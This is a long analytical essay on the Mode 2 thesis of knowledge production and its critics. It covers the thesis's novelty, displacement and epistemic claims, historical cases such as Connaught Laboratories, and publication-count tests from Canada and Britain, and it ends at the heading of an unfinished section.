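# Critiques of the Mode 2 Thesis of Knowledge Production, as History and as Advocacy

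## What the Mode 2 thesis claims

The Mode 2 thesis is an account of how research changed in the second half of the twentieth century. In *The New Production of Knowledge*, Gibbons, Limoges and colleagues (1994) argued that a new way of producing knowledge, Mode 2, was growing alongside the familiar academic one, Mode 1. In Mode 1, researchers work mainly in universities on problems that matter to their discipline, and fellow specialists judge the results. In Mode 2, people from several disciplines and kinds of organisation work on a problem that somebody needs solved, and those who need the solution help judge the work. Policy-makers and many researchers took up the idea, but some historians, philosophers and sociologists of science were much less enthusiastic. The debate since then has been about whether the description is accurate and whether the thesis also advocates the change it describes.

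The six authors were Michael Gibbons, Camille Limoges, Helga Nowotny, Simon Schwartzman, Peter Scott and Martin Trow. Some of them had first-hand experience of research policy. Gibbons once directed the science policy research unit at the University of Sussex. Scott edited *The Times Higher Education Supplement* and later ran Kingston University. Nowotny, a professor of social studies of science in Zurich, went on to chair the European Union's advisory board on research. FRN, a Swedish public research council, holds the book's copyright.

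*‘Mode 2’ Revisited*, by three of the six (Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons, 2003), later traced the idea to three policy changes: steering, commercialisation and accountability. Steering means that funders choose the priorities: the European Union through its Framework programmes, ministries through their own research programmes, and research councils through themed programmes where they had once mostly funded the best proposals they received. Commercialisation covers both the search for non-public funding and the growing interest of universities in owning and selling what their researchers find. Accountability means the spread of audit and evaluation, with Britain's Research Assessment Exercise, a periodic grading of university research, as a leading example. Jacob (2001), writing about European public universities, listed similar changes, including tied funding, knowledge made to order for particular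 user groups, and a shift from funding science to funding innovation. Few people dispute that policy moved this way, but the six also held that knowledge production itself was changing.

Gibbons and colleagues explain Mode 2 by a parallel growth in the supply of researchers and the demand for specialised knowledge, which they call the core of their thesis. After the Second World War, universities took in far more students and made research a distinct function, and so trained more researchers than the disciplines could absorb. The surplus went into government laboratories, companies, think-tanks and consultancies, where they could do competent research and judge what the universities produced. Meanwhile, firms facing international competition wanted more specialised knowledge, as did governments, public inquiries and interest groups worried about, for example, a hazardous technology. Faster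 transport and telecommunications let the scattered sites work together. Gibbons and colleagues therefore see Mode 2 as an outgrowth of Mode 1 and a result of its success.

### The five attributes, in one polluted water supply

Gibbons and colleagues define Mode 1 broadly, as the ideas, methods, values and norms by which scientists extended the model of Newtonian physics to one field after another and oversaw what counted as sound practice. They say that many people equate Mode 1 with science. They describe Mode 2 through five attributes that contrast with Mode 1. They call the contrast a heuristic for seeing differences, and admit that nobody could yet tell the two modes apart in every case.

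An invented example can illustrate the attributes, though the authors point to the environmental sciences as a good source of real ones. Suppose that the wells supplying a small town contain too much nitrate, most of it from fertiliser on nearby farms. In Mode 1, a hydrologist might study how nitrate moves through chalk to fill a gap in the theory of flow in fractured rock. The hydrologist would submit the paper to a hydrology journal, and someone might eventually use it to clean up a well.

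Mode 2 work on the same nitrate begins in a *context of application*, which includes where the problem arises, where people develop the methods, where the results go and who decides what they are for. The work has to be useful to somebody from the beginning, and all the parties negotiate over it throughout. The town's team therefore starts with the need to bring the wells under a legal limit while keeping the farms solvent, and the farmers' margins help to determine which measurements are worth taking. *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994) distinguishes this from ordinary applied science, in which somebody puts finished theory to work. Its first chapter gives the example of the hypersonic aircraft, whose engine has to burn its fuel in a supersonic airflow beyond Mach 6. No installation on the ground could reproduce the speeds, pressures and temperatures involved, wind-tunnel runs lasted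 a few seconds, and the simulations lacked a predictive law for turbulence. Engineers had little finished science to apply, and many of the programmes were devoted to producing the instruments and techniques needed to find out what the problems were.

*Transdisciplinarity* requires participants to build a shared framework while they work on the problem, and the result can't easily be divided into one contribution per discipline. For the town, this might be a model that links ploughing dates, rainfall, groundwater flow and the price of wheat. No hydrologist would have built it alone, and it would not obviously fit in an agronomy journal. Gibbons and colleagues nevertheless count such a model as a contribution to knowledge, with its own theoretical structures and methods. It also spreads differently from disciplinary knowledge. The water company and the farmers learn the results by taking part,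 and the model reaches the next valley mainly because a team member moves on to work on the problem there.

The thesis also claims that research takes place at a *diversity of sites*. The sampling might happen in the water company's laboratory, the modelling at a university, the crop trials at a consultancy and the monitoring at a government agency. Each organisation contributes money and attaches different expectations to it. No central body plans the composition of the team, which changes as the problem changes. Once the wells are clean, the group dissolves and its members join other groups, but the network of people who know how to work in this way persists.

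Gibbons and colleagues pair *reflexivity* with *social accountability*. Accountability starts well before anyone publishes a result, because residents, farmers and environmental groups want a say in how the problem is defined and which parts of it come first. Reflexivity is the effect on the researchers, who cannot do the job without trying to see it from the standpoint of everyone involved. Chemistry alone cannot answer whether to pay farmers to leave fields fallow or to build a treatment plant, and a hydrologist who has had to consider how each option looks to a tenant farmer will probably choose different things to study. They expected practical work to make scientists more sensitive to wider consequences, contrary to what many would assume.

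The last feature is *quality control*. In Mode 1, peers judge whether work is good, and people become peers by having done good work themselves. Mode 2 adds further tests, such as whether the solution will compete in the market, whether it will be cost-effective, and whether people will accept it. The nitrate model could satisfy every hydrologist and still fail because no farmer can afford what it recommends. *The New Production of Knowledge* acknowledges the fear that broader criteria would mean weaker ones, but replies that this does not follow. Nine years later, though, an article by Nowotny and colleagues conceded that clear and unchallengeable criteria might no longer be available. *Re-Thinking Science: Mode 2 in Societal Context*, a longer version of that article by Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons, keeps scientific excellence as an indispensable criterion among the others.

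### Four claims and a possible recommendation

One can accept the whole nitrate story and still reject the thesis, since nobody doubts that some research happens this way. In their literature review, *Re-thinking new knowledge production*, Hessels and van Lente recommended dividing the thesis into its component claims and investigating each separately. The 1994 text contains at least four claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

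Gibbons and colleagues claim that Mode 2 is a fundamentally new way of producing knowledge, dating from after the Second World War. When enough things are done differently, they write, one may say that "a new form has emerged" (p. 10), and a page later they call it "irreversible". But they allow that existing practice might accommodate the changes without a new label, and they leave the final answer partly to further data. They also grant that fields such as chemical and aeronautical engineering already shared some of the context of application before becoming ordinary university disciplines. They see Mode 2's context as new in being more complex, with a wider range of demands on the research.

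The displacement claim, that Mode 2 is replacing or reshaping older institutions, varies considerably in wording, and it matters which version a critic addresses. In the introduction, Mode 2 is "not supplanting but rather is supplementing" Mode 1 (p. 14), and universities are "only one type of player", though still a major one (p. 11). A later passage makes the bolder forecast that universities will make up "perhaps only a small part" of the knowledge-producing sector (p. 85), which Godin and Gingras (1999) chose to test in *L’impact de la recherche en collaboration et le rôle des universités*. The publisher's description promised a new mode that was "replacing or reforming established institutions". In 2003 Nowotny and colleagues summarised the popular, simplified form of the thesis as the claim that Mode 2 was superseding Mode 1; the longer version of the article adds "although not replaced".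 The mildest of these statements requires only some growth outside the universities, while the forecast on page 85 requires the universities' share to fall a long way.

The claim that the attributes of Mode 2 form a package connects the other parts of the thesis. Gibbons and colleagues write that the trends amount to a transformation "not singly but in their interaction and combination" (p. 1). In the loop they describe, a context of application draws in many disciplines and organisations, and this mixture requires new forms of quality control, which make the research more accountable and reflexive. Gibbons's (2000) one-sentence restatement of the thesis requires that the new practices be coherent and that they differ from the current ones. Yet Gibbons and colleagues also write that the attributes are "not present in every instance of Mode 2" (p. 8), so the package has to be a tendency, and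 they do not specify how strong it is.

The thesis also makes the epistemic claim that what counts as good knowledge has changed, along with the organisation of research. The first chapter of *The New Production of Knowledge* states that the epistemological status of Mode 2 knowledge "does not follow traditional, that is, disciplinary criteria". It adds that the structures by which a community of specialists certifies a finding are lacking or dysfunctional in transdisciplinary work. The introduction is more cautious and denies any suggestion that Mode 2 practitioners depart from the norms of scientific method. Some critics accepted the account of how research organisation was changing but held that the core of science remained untouched. In the longer article, Nowotny and colleagues allowed that this objection, if true, would radically undermine the whole thesis.

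That worry shaped the sequel, *Re-Thinking Science* (Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons, 2001), which divided contextualisation into weak, middle-range and strong forms, according to how far society and research shape each other. National research programmes are at the weak end, and work tied to movements such as feminism or environmentalism is at the strong end. The book used the term agora, after the public square of a Greek city, for the space in which experts, organisations and publics raise problems and produce knowledge together. It also argued that knowledge now has to be socially robust as well as reliable, meaning that its validity rests on a wide community of producers, traders and users and no longer mainly on a closed circle of scientists. The longer article goes further and calls socially robust knowledge arguably superior to merely reliable knowledge.

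It is harder to settle whether the thesis is also a recommendation. On their first page, Gibbons and colleagues write, "No judgement is made as to the value of these trends". Fourteen pages later, they write that national institutions "need to be de-centred" and that it falls to governments to "punch holes in the very institutions" that earlier governments set up to maintain their science. They warn that institutions that stay closed risk scientific isolation. One can read this as advice only for governments that accept the forecast and want to benefit from it, or as the reason Gibbons and colleagues made the forecast. Gibbons was more direct later. His lecture *What kind of university* told universities to decide which modes of knowledge production to invest in, and *Engagement with the Community* (Gibbons, 2005) argued that universities must become sites for producing socially robust knowledge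 and that their future autonomy depends on it.

### What evidence would bear on each

The authors later described both books as reflective essays. They left most of the testing of their claims to others, and the tests differ from claim to claim.

To test whether Mode 2 is new, historians would have to look for research with the five attributes before 1945 and estimate how much of it there was. A few early cases would refute the claim that no such research existed, but not the weaker claim that it went from being an exception to being common practice. Testing the weaker claim requires measuring how the proportion of such research changed from a baseline year.

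Displacement can be measured by counting who publishes and who spends the research money, and tracking how the shares change over time. Godin and Gingras point out that growth in research outside universities can mean that other organisations work on their own, in which case the universities' share falls, or that they work with academics, in which case it need not fall. A count therefore has to separate joint papers from the rest. A count of papers will also miss some Mode 2 results if these travel with people more than through journals, so a finding that universities dominate the journals is weaker evidence against the thesis than it first appears. It is still some evidence, because the thesis includes a forecast about the whole sector.

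Testing the claim that the five attributes come as a package would require scoring a sample of projects on each attribute separately and checking whether the scores rise and fall together. Pointing to projects with all five is not enough, because anyone who looks for such projects can expect to find some. The informative cases are projects with some attributes but not others, such as a company laboratory that works in a context of application but answers to nobody outside the firm. If such cases are common, the five attributes are separate trends.

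Testing the epistemic claim requires close study of how people accept or reject findings. Nowotny and colleagues report that by 2003 British research councils had put representatives of users on their panels, but this shows outsiders helping to decide which work deserves money or a high grade, not whether a result is true. Evidence for the stronger reading would be cases in which users' judgement changed or replaced what specialists took to be established. In the nitrate example, the farmers may well determine that the team studies fallow fields, but the epistemic claim requires that they also have some part in determining how much nitrate a fallow field leaks.

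No count could settle whether the recommendation is right, because a trend can be real and still be one that a government ought to resist. The relevant evidence is partly the wording of the books and how officials used them, and partly the record of what funders got when they asked for Mode 2 research.

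## The historical argument that Mode 2 is not new

Most of the historical criticism of the Mode 2 thesis comes down to a short argument:

1. The novelty claim is that research with the five attributes is a fundamentally new way of producing knowledge, dating from after the Second World War.
2. Scientists did research with the five attributes before 1945.
3. So the novelty claim is false.

The critics agree that Mode 2 is not new but give quite different histories. Some think that research has always mixed the two modes, some that Mode 2 is older, and others that both took shape in the late nineteenth century. These histories can't all be right, and some would damage the thesis much less than others.

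### What scientists said and what they did

Benoît Godin argued in *Writing Performative History* (1998) that Mode 2 is not new. He and Trépanier gave a shorter version of the argument in *Présentation* (2000), alongside similar criticisms by Peter Weingart and Terry Shinn. They think research has probably always been in Mode 2, to a degree that varied with the period and the discipline, and that Gibbons and colleagues missed this because they mistook how scientists talk for how they work. Scientists have long described their work as free inquiry that only other scientists can judge. Anyone who takes this as an accurate picture of 1930 and compares it with how a laboratory of 1990 actually got its money and chose its problems will find a great transformation, even if laboratories have hardly changed.

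There is decent evidence that scientists had their own reasons to talk this way. In a 2000 article comparing Mode 2 with their triple helix model, Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff describe how American industrialists gave large fortunes to universities in the late nineteenth century. Many professors feared that the donors would want to hire and fire them and choose their topics. The physicist Henry Rowland responded with a doctrine of pure research, which held that any interference by people with outside interests would harm science. Rowland later did applied work himself, advising on the Niagara Falls power scheme and patenting a printing telegraph. In 1942, while the Nazis were promoting a racial science and Trofim Lysenko was attacking genetics in the Soviet Union, the sociologist Robert Merton set out the norms of science, among them universalism and scepticism. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff see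 Rowland and Merton as each defending science against a particular threat. Sociologists then used Merton's norms for many years as a basis for studying how scientists behave.

Godin's argument about past research practice is mainly about money. Gibbons and colleagues trace Mode 2 to the years after the Second World War. Godin and Trépanier find this date surprising, because that was when scientists first had regular funds for their research. Before 1945 scientists had to canvass for money, and Godin and Trépanier conclude that this put them closer to the market than scientists are today, when peers decide which projects to fund.

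The argument is weakest where it moves from needing money to being close to a market. A physicist who asks a banker to pay for a spectroscope depends on the banker, but the banker may want only public credit for the gift. The physicist's work moves towards Mode 2 only if the patron influences which problem is chosen or how the result is judged, and patrons varied a lot in this. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff trace the peer review of American government grants to the practice of private foundations in the 1920s and 1930s, so a scientist who applied to a foundation before the war may well have been judged by other scientists. Franzmann, Jansen and Münte, in *Legitimizing Science*, describe scientists having to raise funds for salaries and apparatus "at an accelerating pace" through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which doesn't suggest a peak before 1945. Godin and Trépanier themselves report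 that by 2000 companies were paying for more than 20 per cent of university research.

Canvassing does show that pre-war scientists lacked the independence they claimed in public, which is enough to support Godin's point about rhetoric. The further claim that they were closer to the market than their successors would require evidence that patrons chose or changed the research.

### Which mode came first

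Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff go further than Godin and argue that Mode 2 came before Mode 1. They call Mode 2 "the original format of science", dating from before universities absorbed science in the nineteenth century. In their view, Mode 1 is a construct that scientists built on top of Mode 2 to justify their autonomy while science was still a fragile institution. They cite Marin Mersenne, the seventeenth-century friar whose letters and visits linked scholars across Europe, and Merton's 1938 dissertation, which traced between 40 and 60 per cent of seventeenth-century discoveries to practical problems in areas such as navigation and mining.

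Merton's figure is a rare attempt to measure any of this, but it fits Godin's mixture better than the claim that Mode 2 came first, since about as many discoveries had no practical origin as had one. It also bears on only one of the five attributes. Transdisciplinarity is especially hard to apply to cases this early, because in 1650 there were few disciplines to cross. If everyone then counted as transdisciplinary, the term would not distinguish one way of working from another.

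Mode 1 also seems to have been more than a construct. McNeely (2009), in *Current Trends in Knowledge Production*, dates the academic disciplines to between 1750 and 1900 and describes how they grew out of research seminars in German universities, first in biblical and classical philology and later in fields such as chemistry. The PhD, the specialised journal, the professional conference and an academic job market for specialists came with them. These are working practices, whatever professors also said about pure science. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff don't hold consistently to the stronger view. They note that universities devoted to pure research existed for many years alongside the more practical land-grant universities. Later in the same article they offer to explain Mode 2 as a "historically emerging structure", which fits poorly with calling it the original format of science.

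Edqvist (2003), in *Layered Science and Science Policies*, finds a similar sequence in the history of research funding in twentieth-century Sweden. Edqvist calls Mode 2 the traditional practice and Mode 1 a post-war phenomenon, which in 2003 was still the dominant layer of publicly funded Swedish science. If this is right, it damages the thesis more than early examples of Mode 2 do, because Mode 1 would have taken hold in the decades when Mode 2 was supposed to be emerging. But the study concerns public funding in one country, and Gibbons and colleagues expected much of Mode 2's growth to happen in companies, consultancies and think-tanks.

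Steve Fuller, in *The Governance of Science* (2000), objected that the thesis seems to place the two modes centuries apart, dating Mode 1 to the Scientific Revolution and Mode 2 to the end of the Second World War or the Cold War. He held that both acquired their institutions in the nineteenth century, Mode 1 in the third quarter and Mode 2 in the fourth, which would put Mode 2 only a generation later. McNeely gives the same order but somewhat different dates. He treats the laboratory as a separate institution that grew up within the disciplines, came to thrive outside universities, and has been slowly taking over from the disciplines since about 1900.

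Ben Martin made a milder version of this argument. *Managing the Institutionalisation of Mode 2 Knowledge Production* (Jacob, 2001) reports his view that university research had never followed the single set of practices that the Mode 1 label implies. He suggested that universities could now be establishing a balance between the modes, after some decades in which Mode 1 had too large a share. Martin therefore accepted that research had recently moved towards Mode 2, and denied only that the move was unprecedented.

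Some of the disagreement about dates arises because the parts of Mode 1 arrived at different times. The disciplines and their journals were in place by the end of the nineteenth century. The doctrine of pure science took longer to develop, from Rowland to Merton. Public funding allocated by scientists themselves came later still. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff connect its arrival in the United States with the 1945 report on post-war science by Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research. Bush's first draft proposed to copy the British method and give each university an amount based on its number of students. The final report replaced this formula with peer review, and the leading scientists who could expect to sit on the committees were likely to favour an elite much like themselves. Whether someone agrees with Fuller or Edqvist will therefore tend to depend on whether they date Mode 1 by its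 disciplines or by its funding.

Martin's version looks the most plausible, because it requires only that the middle of the twentieth century was unusual. Proponents of Mode 2 could also accept it most easily. They would have to give up the claim that the change is irreversible, but could keep much of their description of what had happened since the 1960s.

### Four early cases

The argument's second premise covers all five attributes, but critics often support it with examples that show only one or two. Scoring some of these examples on each attribute shows how far the premise holds.

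Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff mention the British competition to find a reliable method of navigation. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea, and appointed a board of admirals, politicians and professors to judge the entries. Both the problem and the test came from shipping. Astronomers, including Tobias Mayer in Göttingen, worked on tables of the moon's position, while John Harrison, a clockmaker with no university training, built a watch that kept time on a rolling ship. Harrison's watch did well on voyages to Jamaica and Barbados in the 1760s. Before paying him in full, the board wanted him to explain the mechanism and prove that other makers could copy it. This was quality control by mixed criteria, including whether enough watches could be made for the navy. The work took place at several kinds of site, but the astronomers and the clockmaker were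 rivals and built no shared framework. The board answered to Parliament, but there is little sign of reflexivity.

The German dye industry is a favourite example of early science-based industry. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff point out that Karl Marx built a general thesis about such industries on this one case, in which William Perkin's research on dyestuffs in Britain led to an industry in Germany. The later history of indigo is closer to Mode 2. Adolf von Baeyer, soon after 1880 the best-known chemist working on the dye, had synthesised it in his Munich laboratory, and BASF and Hoechst acquired the rights. His method was too expensive to compete with plant indigo, so the companies' chemists spent most of two decades looking for a cheaper one. BASF began selling synthetic indigo in 1897, using a reaction discovered by a chemist in Zurich. The research had a context of application and took place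 at several kinds of site, and the price of plant indigo was as important a test of it as any referee's judgement. It was less like Mode 2 in that it was mostly organic chemistry, with some engineering, and nobody consulted the growers in India, whose trade collapsed.

Fuller's own example is the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes, which he described as joint ventures of the German state, industry and the universities, a century ahead of the arrangements that Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff call a triple helix. His dates are slightly off, though his general point still holds. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran the institutes, began in 1911, after the last quarter of the nineteenth century and 83 years before *The New Production of Knowledge*. The imperial institute for physics and technology in Berlin, which the state established in 1887 on land given by the industrialist Werner von Siemens, would fit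 his chronology better.

The institutes' attributes are a bigger problem for the argument. The institute for coal research in Mülheim had industrial backing and found a way to turn coal into liquid fuel in the 1920s, which is clearly research in a context of application. But the society's guiding principle was to find an outstanding scientist, build an institute around him and let him choose what to study. This is close to the Mode 1 ideal, though with better funding than most universities could offer. Joint funding by state and industry is compatible with either mode and is not one of Mode 2's five attributes.

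The most useful case is the Connaught Laboratories at the University of Toronto, because Malissard (2000), in *Les « Start-Up » de jadis*, compared their research with the description in the 1994 book. John FitzGerald, a professor of hygiene, founded the laboratories in May 1914. Diphtheria and other infections were causing alarming numbers of deaths in Ontario, and the serums and vaccines against them were very expensive or sometimes unavailable in Canada. In 1916 the province began giving some of these products away, which guaranteed the laboratories a buyer, and other provinces followed. Insulin was the laboratories' main source of income from the 1920s to the mid-1950s, followed by polio vaccines, and they used the income to support their research.

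Malissard finds several of the attributes here. The researchers developed the problem, the theory and the solution together, and what they learned from making one product often helped with the next, as when work on insulin helped them produce heparin. Production came first when demand was high, so the laboratories published less during the Second World War, when military orders stretched them, and in the late 1950s, when they were making Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Many of the early staff were doctors who became biochemists or virologists on the job, while these specialities were still separating from one another. People from different specialities often wrote papers together, and one collaboration produced a medium for growing poliovirus, a crucial advance. Social, economic and political considerations, as well as the opinion of peers, affected how the work was assessed.

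Connaught fits the other two attributes less well. Mode 2 teams are supposed to cross organisations and dissolve when the problem changes, but Connaught stayed inside one university for almost sixty years. The field as a whole was more varied. Malissard notes that by the end of the nineteenth century, governments, the city of New York, companies such as Hoechst and public donors to the Pasteur Institute were all supporting research of this kind. Provincial health officials influenced Connaught as buyers, but there is no indication that patients or parents helped decide what it studied.

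Malissard found a similar pattern at the University of Montreal, where Armand Frappier set up an institute in 1938 on Toronto's model. Its charter required it to spend any profit from its products on research. The Quebec government gave it $75,000 and preferential purchasing, partly to challenge Toronto's dominance. Its main product was BCG, a vaccine against tuberculosis. Researchers who analysed vaccination records to see how well BCG worked noticed broader effects on immunity, and in 1970 the institute published on BCG's possible role in preventing some leukaemias. Production thus led to research that nobody had planned, although the publication came well after the war.

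The scores for the four main cases are as follows.

| Case | Context of application | Transdisciplinarity | Diversity of sites | Reflexivity and accountability | New quality control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude prize, from 1714 | Yes | Unclear, as there were few disciplines | Yes | Partly, to Parliament | Yes |
| Synthetic indigo, 1880–1897 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes, from 1911 | In some institutes | In some institutes | Partly | Partly, to donors and the state | Mostly peers |
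| Connaught Laboratories, from 1914 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly, to provincial governments | Yes |

These judgements are rough, and a specialist in any of the cases might change some of them, but no case clearly shows reflexivity and accountability. American agricultural experiment stations, which Congress began to fund in 1887 and which mostly belonged to land-grant colleges, might be a stronger example. Farmers' organisations lobbied the stations about what to study, and the stations depended on their goodwill. But it would take some investigation to show that the researchers had become more reflexive, and not just more careful about upsetting farmers.

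### New in kind and new in extent

If the novelty claim means that Mode 2 is new in kind, one good counterexample would refute it, but even many counterexamples would not refute the claim that Mode 2 is more widespread than before.

The claim that Mode 2 is new in kind probably fails. Connaught does not clearly have two of the five attributes, but Gibbons and colleagues allow that not every instance of Mode 2 has them all. A laboratory in 1914 could therefore be in Mode 2 without all five, just as a project in 1994 could. Gibbons and colleagues could fall back on the attribute that the early cases mostly lack, and argue that the number of outsiders who help to define the problem is new. That thesis would be narrower than the one they published, and historians would have to examine cases such as the experiment stations more closely before accepting it.

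The 1994 book contains a partial answer to the historians. Gibbons and colleagues called chemical and aeronautical engineering new forms of knowledge but not necessarily new forms of knowledge production, because they soon settled down as university disciplines. One could say the same of the specialities that grew up at Connaught, although they took about half a century to do so, which is longer than "soon" suggests. Gibbons and colleagues also remarked that opponents of a new idea tend to call it misguided, then ignore it, and finally claim it as their own invention. This may be true of some ideas, but it does not answer historians who point to a vaccine laboratory from 1914.

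When three of the six returned to the subject, Nowotny and colleagues (2003) granted that the diversity of sites was arguably not especially new, since research communities had always crossed national borders. But they maintained that information technology had made communication instantaneous and unconstrained, where earlier researchers had relied on letters, telephones and meetings. They also maintained that new kinds of organisation had joined in, including think-tanks, management consultants and activist groups. Communication is much faster than it was by Mersenne's letters, but this looks like a difference of degree. The activist groups are more interesting, because the early cases lack them. Nowotny and colleagues also denied that Mode 2 was ever a new label for applied science. That is a fair reply to critics who cite any practical research as a precedent, but not to Malissard, who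 carefully made the same distinction in the case of Connaught.

They didn't otherwise argue with the historians in that article. They listed the complaint that the characteristics of Mode 2 were less novel than they had suggested, but singled out other criticisms as well-founded. They summarised Edqvist's essay, which appeared in the same journal issue, without replying to its account of which mode came first. Two years earlier, in a passage of *Re-Thinking Science* that Jacob quotes, they had endorsed the view that the organisation of research had changed radically, but found "little support" for a similar change in its core epistemologies and methodologies. The novelty claim therefore rests mainly on organisation, where the historical cases against it are strongest.

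The thesis is much easier to defend as a claim about the extent of Mode 2. Gibbons and colleagues explained Mode 2 by growth in supply and demand, and a handful of pre-war laboratories is consistent with a large rise in both. Even Godin's statement that research was always in Mode 2 to varying degrees allows for an increase. Historians can still object to the assumption that Mode 2 started from almost nothing. Gantet (2022), in *L'histoire des savoirs*, reports that the historian Jakob Vogel objected similarly in 2004 to the broader idea of a knowledge society, which he thought falsely assumed that knowledge had little social or political role before 1945.

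A claim about the extent of Mode 2 research also has to specify whether it concerns the amount or the share. In an invented example, a country had 1,000 researchers in 1930, with 300 working in something like Mode 2, and 50,000 in 1990, with 10,000 working that way. The amount of Mode 2 research grew more than thirtyfold, while its share fell from 30 to 20 per cent. A growing supply of researchers and a growing demand for expertise would explain the increase in amount, but the claim that the mode of production has been transformed seems to require a rising share. Nowotny and colleagues made a claim about share in 2003, when they wrote that pure research was now a minority preoccupation even in universities, but they gave no figure and identified no earlier year in which it had been the majority.

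The disagreement about which mode came first matters in practice because the measured change depends heavily on the earlier year chosen for comparison. If Martin is right, the share of Mode 2 research fell in the middle of the century and then recovered. Someone who starts counting in 1960 will therefore find a new mode emerging, even though there may have been very little change since 1930.

Connaught's later history fits Martin's account. In the 1960s the university came to see its multidisciplinary approach and on-the-job training as weaknesses. Ken Ferguson, the last director before the university gave up the laboratories, recalled that "we were not academic enough". Toronto reorganised the teaching of microbiology and reasserted the role of the medical faculty, which Malissard describes as a turn towards Mode 1. The laboratories opened three new buildings in June 1966, but the University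 of Toronto's *Chapter 12*, part of a history of Connaught, covers the following years under the title "Drifting Apart". In 1972 the university sold the laboratories to the Canada Development Corporation, an investment company created by the federal government. Malissard suggests, only as a plausible hypothesis, that Montreal's institute went through a similar change, so the evidence for a retreat comes mostly from one university.

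A single return from Mode 2 to Mode 1 casts doubt on the claim that the shift is "irreversible", but it doesn't establish that research as a whole alternates between the two. Malissard warns against replacing an account of rupture with one in which nothing fundamental ever changes. He thinks the two modes can coexist and that either can predominate for a time.

Mode 2 could still be defended as new on the ground that a large enough change in extent amounts to a change in kind. The New Production of Knowledge came close to this argument in 1994, when it said that enough differences in practice entitle one to speak of a new form. Wage labour existed long before the factory system, and few historians would conclude that industrial capitalism was nothing new. For research, the comparable change would be that universities and funders had begun to organise careers, budgets and evaluation around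 Mode 2, so that people who worked in this way no longer had to justify it. Connaught's researchers had plenty of customers and published extensively, but their university still found them insufficiently academic. If researchers in a laboratory like theirs could now expect promotion and stable funding for the same work, something important would have changed, even though the work had a precedent in 1914.

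## Testing the thesis with publication counts

The early cases show that some scientists worked in something like Mode 2 before 1945, but they do not show what happened to universities afterwards. Gibbons and colleagues forecast that universities would become a small part of the research system. Nearly every scientific article gives its authors' addresses, so if this change was under way, the proportion of articles with a university address should have fallen.

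### Sorting articles by address

The method is simple but laborious. A researcher takes every indexed article with at least one address in the chosen country, standardizes the spellings of each institution's name, and assigns each address to a sector, such as universities, hospitals, government or industry. The British and Canadian counts of the 1990s relied on the Science Citation Index, which then covered about 3,500 leading journals.

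In *Where Is Science Going?*, Hicks and Katz (1996) reported an early test of the thesis for Britain, carried out at the Sussex unit that Gibbons had once directed. They looked for five trends that Gibbons and colleagues or the physicist John Ziman had described: more application, interdisciplinarity, networking and international work, and a greater concentration of resources. They found that researchers increasingly worked in networks, at home and abroad, and that research might be becoming more interdisciplinary. The evidence on application was ambiguous, which is awkward for the thesis because the context of application is supposed to set off the other changes.

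Networks grew substantially. Times Higher Education's *Collaboration sweeps research* (1995) describes a study that the same two researchers did with Margaret Sharp and Ben Martin. Between 1981 and 1991 the proportion of British papers with authors at more than one institution rose from 28 to 40 per cent. More than 2,000 firms published something during the 1980s, but only 11 per cent of them published more than one paper a year. Britain therefore had many new sites, but most contributed very little to the journals.

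The most direct test of the forecast came from Canada. Godin and Gingras counted articles, reviews and notes with a Canadian address from 1980 to 1995. They sorted the addresses into universities, hospitals, industry, federal and provincial government, and a category for museums, colleges and non-profit organisations. Universities appeared on 75.0 per cent of the articles in 1980 and 81.9 per cent in 1995. Industry's output doubled, from 595 articles to 1,191, but its share of the total rose only from 3.8 to 4.6 per cent. Federal laboratories also published more, but the proportion of articles on which they appeared fell from 15.6 to 13.1 per cent.

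Godin and Gingras attribute this combination to collaboration. The sectors outside the universities wrote 31.5 per cent of their articles with a university in 1980 and 48.9 per cent in 1995. Britain seems to have followed a similar path, since Hicks and Katz found in a later report that universities contributed to 59.2 per cent of British articles in 1981 and 64.3 per cent in 1994. In *The Place of Universities in the System of Knowledge Production*, a journal article that followed the Canadian note, Godin and Gingras (2000) concluded that research sites had diversified but that universities remained at the centre.

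### How every sector can grow at once

The Canadian percentages add up to more than 100 because Godin and Gingras gave full credit for an article to every sector listed in its addresses. An article by a university chemist and a mining company engineer counts once for universities and once for industry. For 1980, they gave 17,724 credits for 15,774 articles, or 1.12 per article. For 1995, they gave 30,885 credits for 25,666 articles, or 1.20 per article.

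When articles carry more credits each, every sector can appear on a larger proportion of them at once. If every company that used to publish alone found an academic co-author, the universities' presence would rise sharply, even if the companies still did most of the work on those articles. A rise from 75.0 to 81.9 per cent is therefore weaker evidence of academic strength than it looks.

One check is to divide each sector's credits by the total number of credits, so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. The universities' share then rises from 66.8 per cent in 1980 to 68.0 per cent in 1995, an increase of just over one percentage point instead of almost seven. Industry's share rises from 3.4 to 3.9 per cent.

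Godin and Gingras report that universities wrote 14.6 per cent of their articles with other sectors in 1980 and 21.0 per cent in 1995. These figures also allow a sharper test of the thesis, because one can use them to estimate how many articles universities and other sectors each wrote without the other.

| Canadian articles | 1980 | 1995 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities alone | about 10,100 (64%) | about 16,600 (65%) | 64% |
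| Universities with another sector | about 1,700 (11%) | about 4,400 (17%) | 155% |
| No university address | 3,936 (25%) | 4,658 (18%) | 18% |
| All | 15,774 | 25,666 | 63% |

The number of articles with no university address grew much more slowly than the total, which counts against the idea that other organisations were replacing universities. Articles by universities working alone grew about as fast as the total, and joint articles increased their share.

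In *The Production of Knowledge in Canada*, Godin, Doré and Larivière extended the count to 1998, when 84.0 per cent of articles had a university address. They counted 3,849 articles without one in 1980 and 3,964 in 1998, so research done without universities had barely grown. The counts for the smaller sectors are less certain. For 1980, Godin and colleagues report 814 industry articles and the earlier note reports 595, although both use the same Canadian database. Sorting the addresses differently can evidently change industry's total by about a third, enough to obscure a rise of one percentage point.

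Counting hospitals as a separate sector also exaggerates the diversification. Nearly half of the Canadian universities' outside collaborators in 1995 were in hospitals. Most of these hospitals were affiliated with a university, but Godin and Gingras counted them separately whenever an author gave the hospital's address. A teaching hospital where professors of medicine see patients is hardly a new site of knowledge production. Counting such hospitals as part of the universities would make the forecast look even less accurate.

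### Companies that stopped publishing

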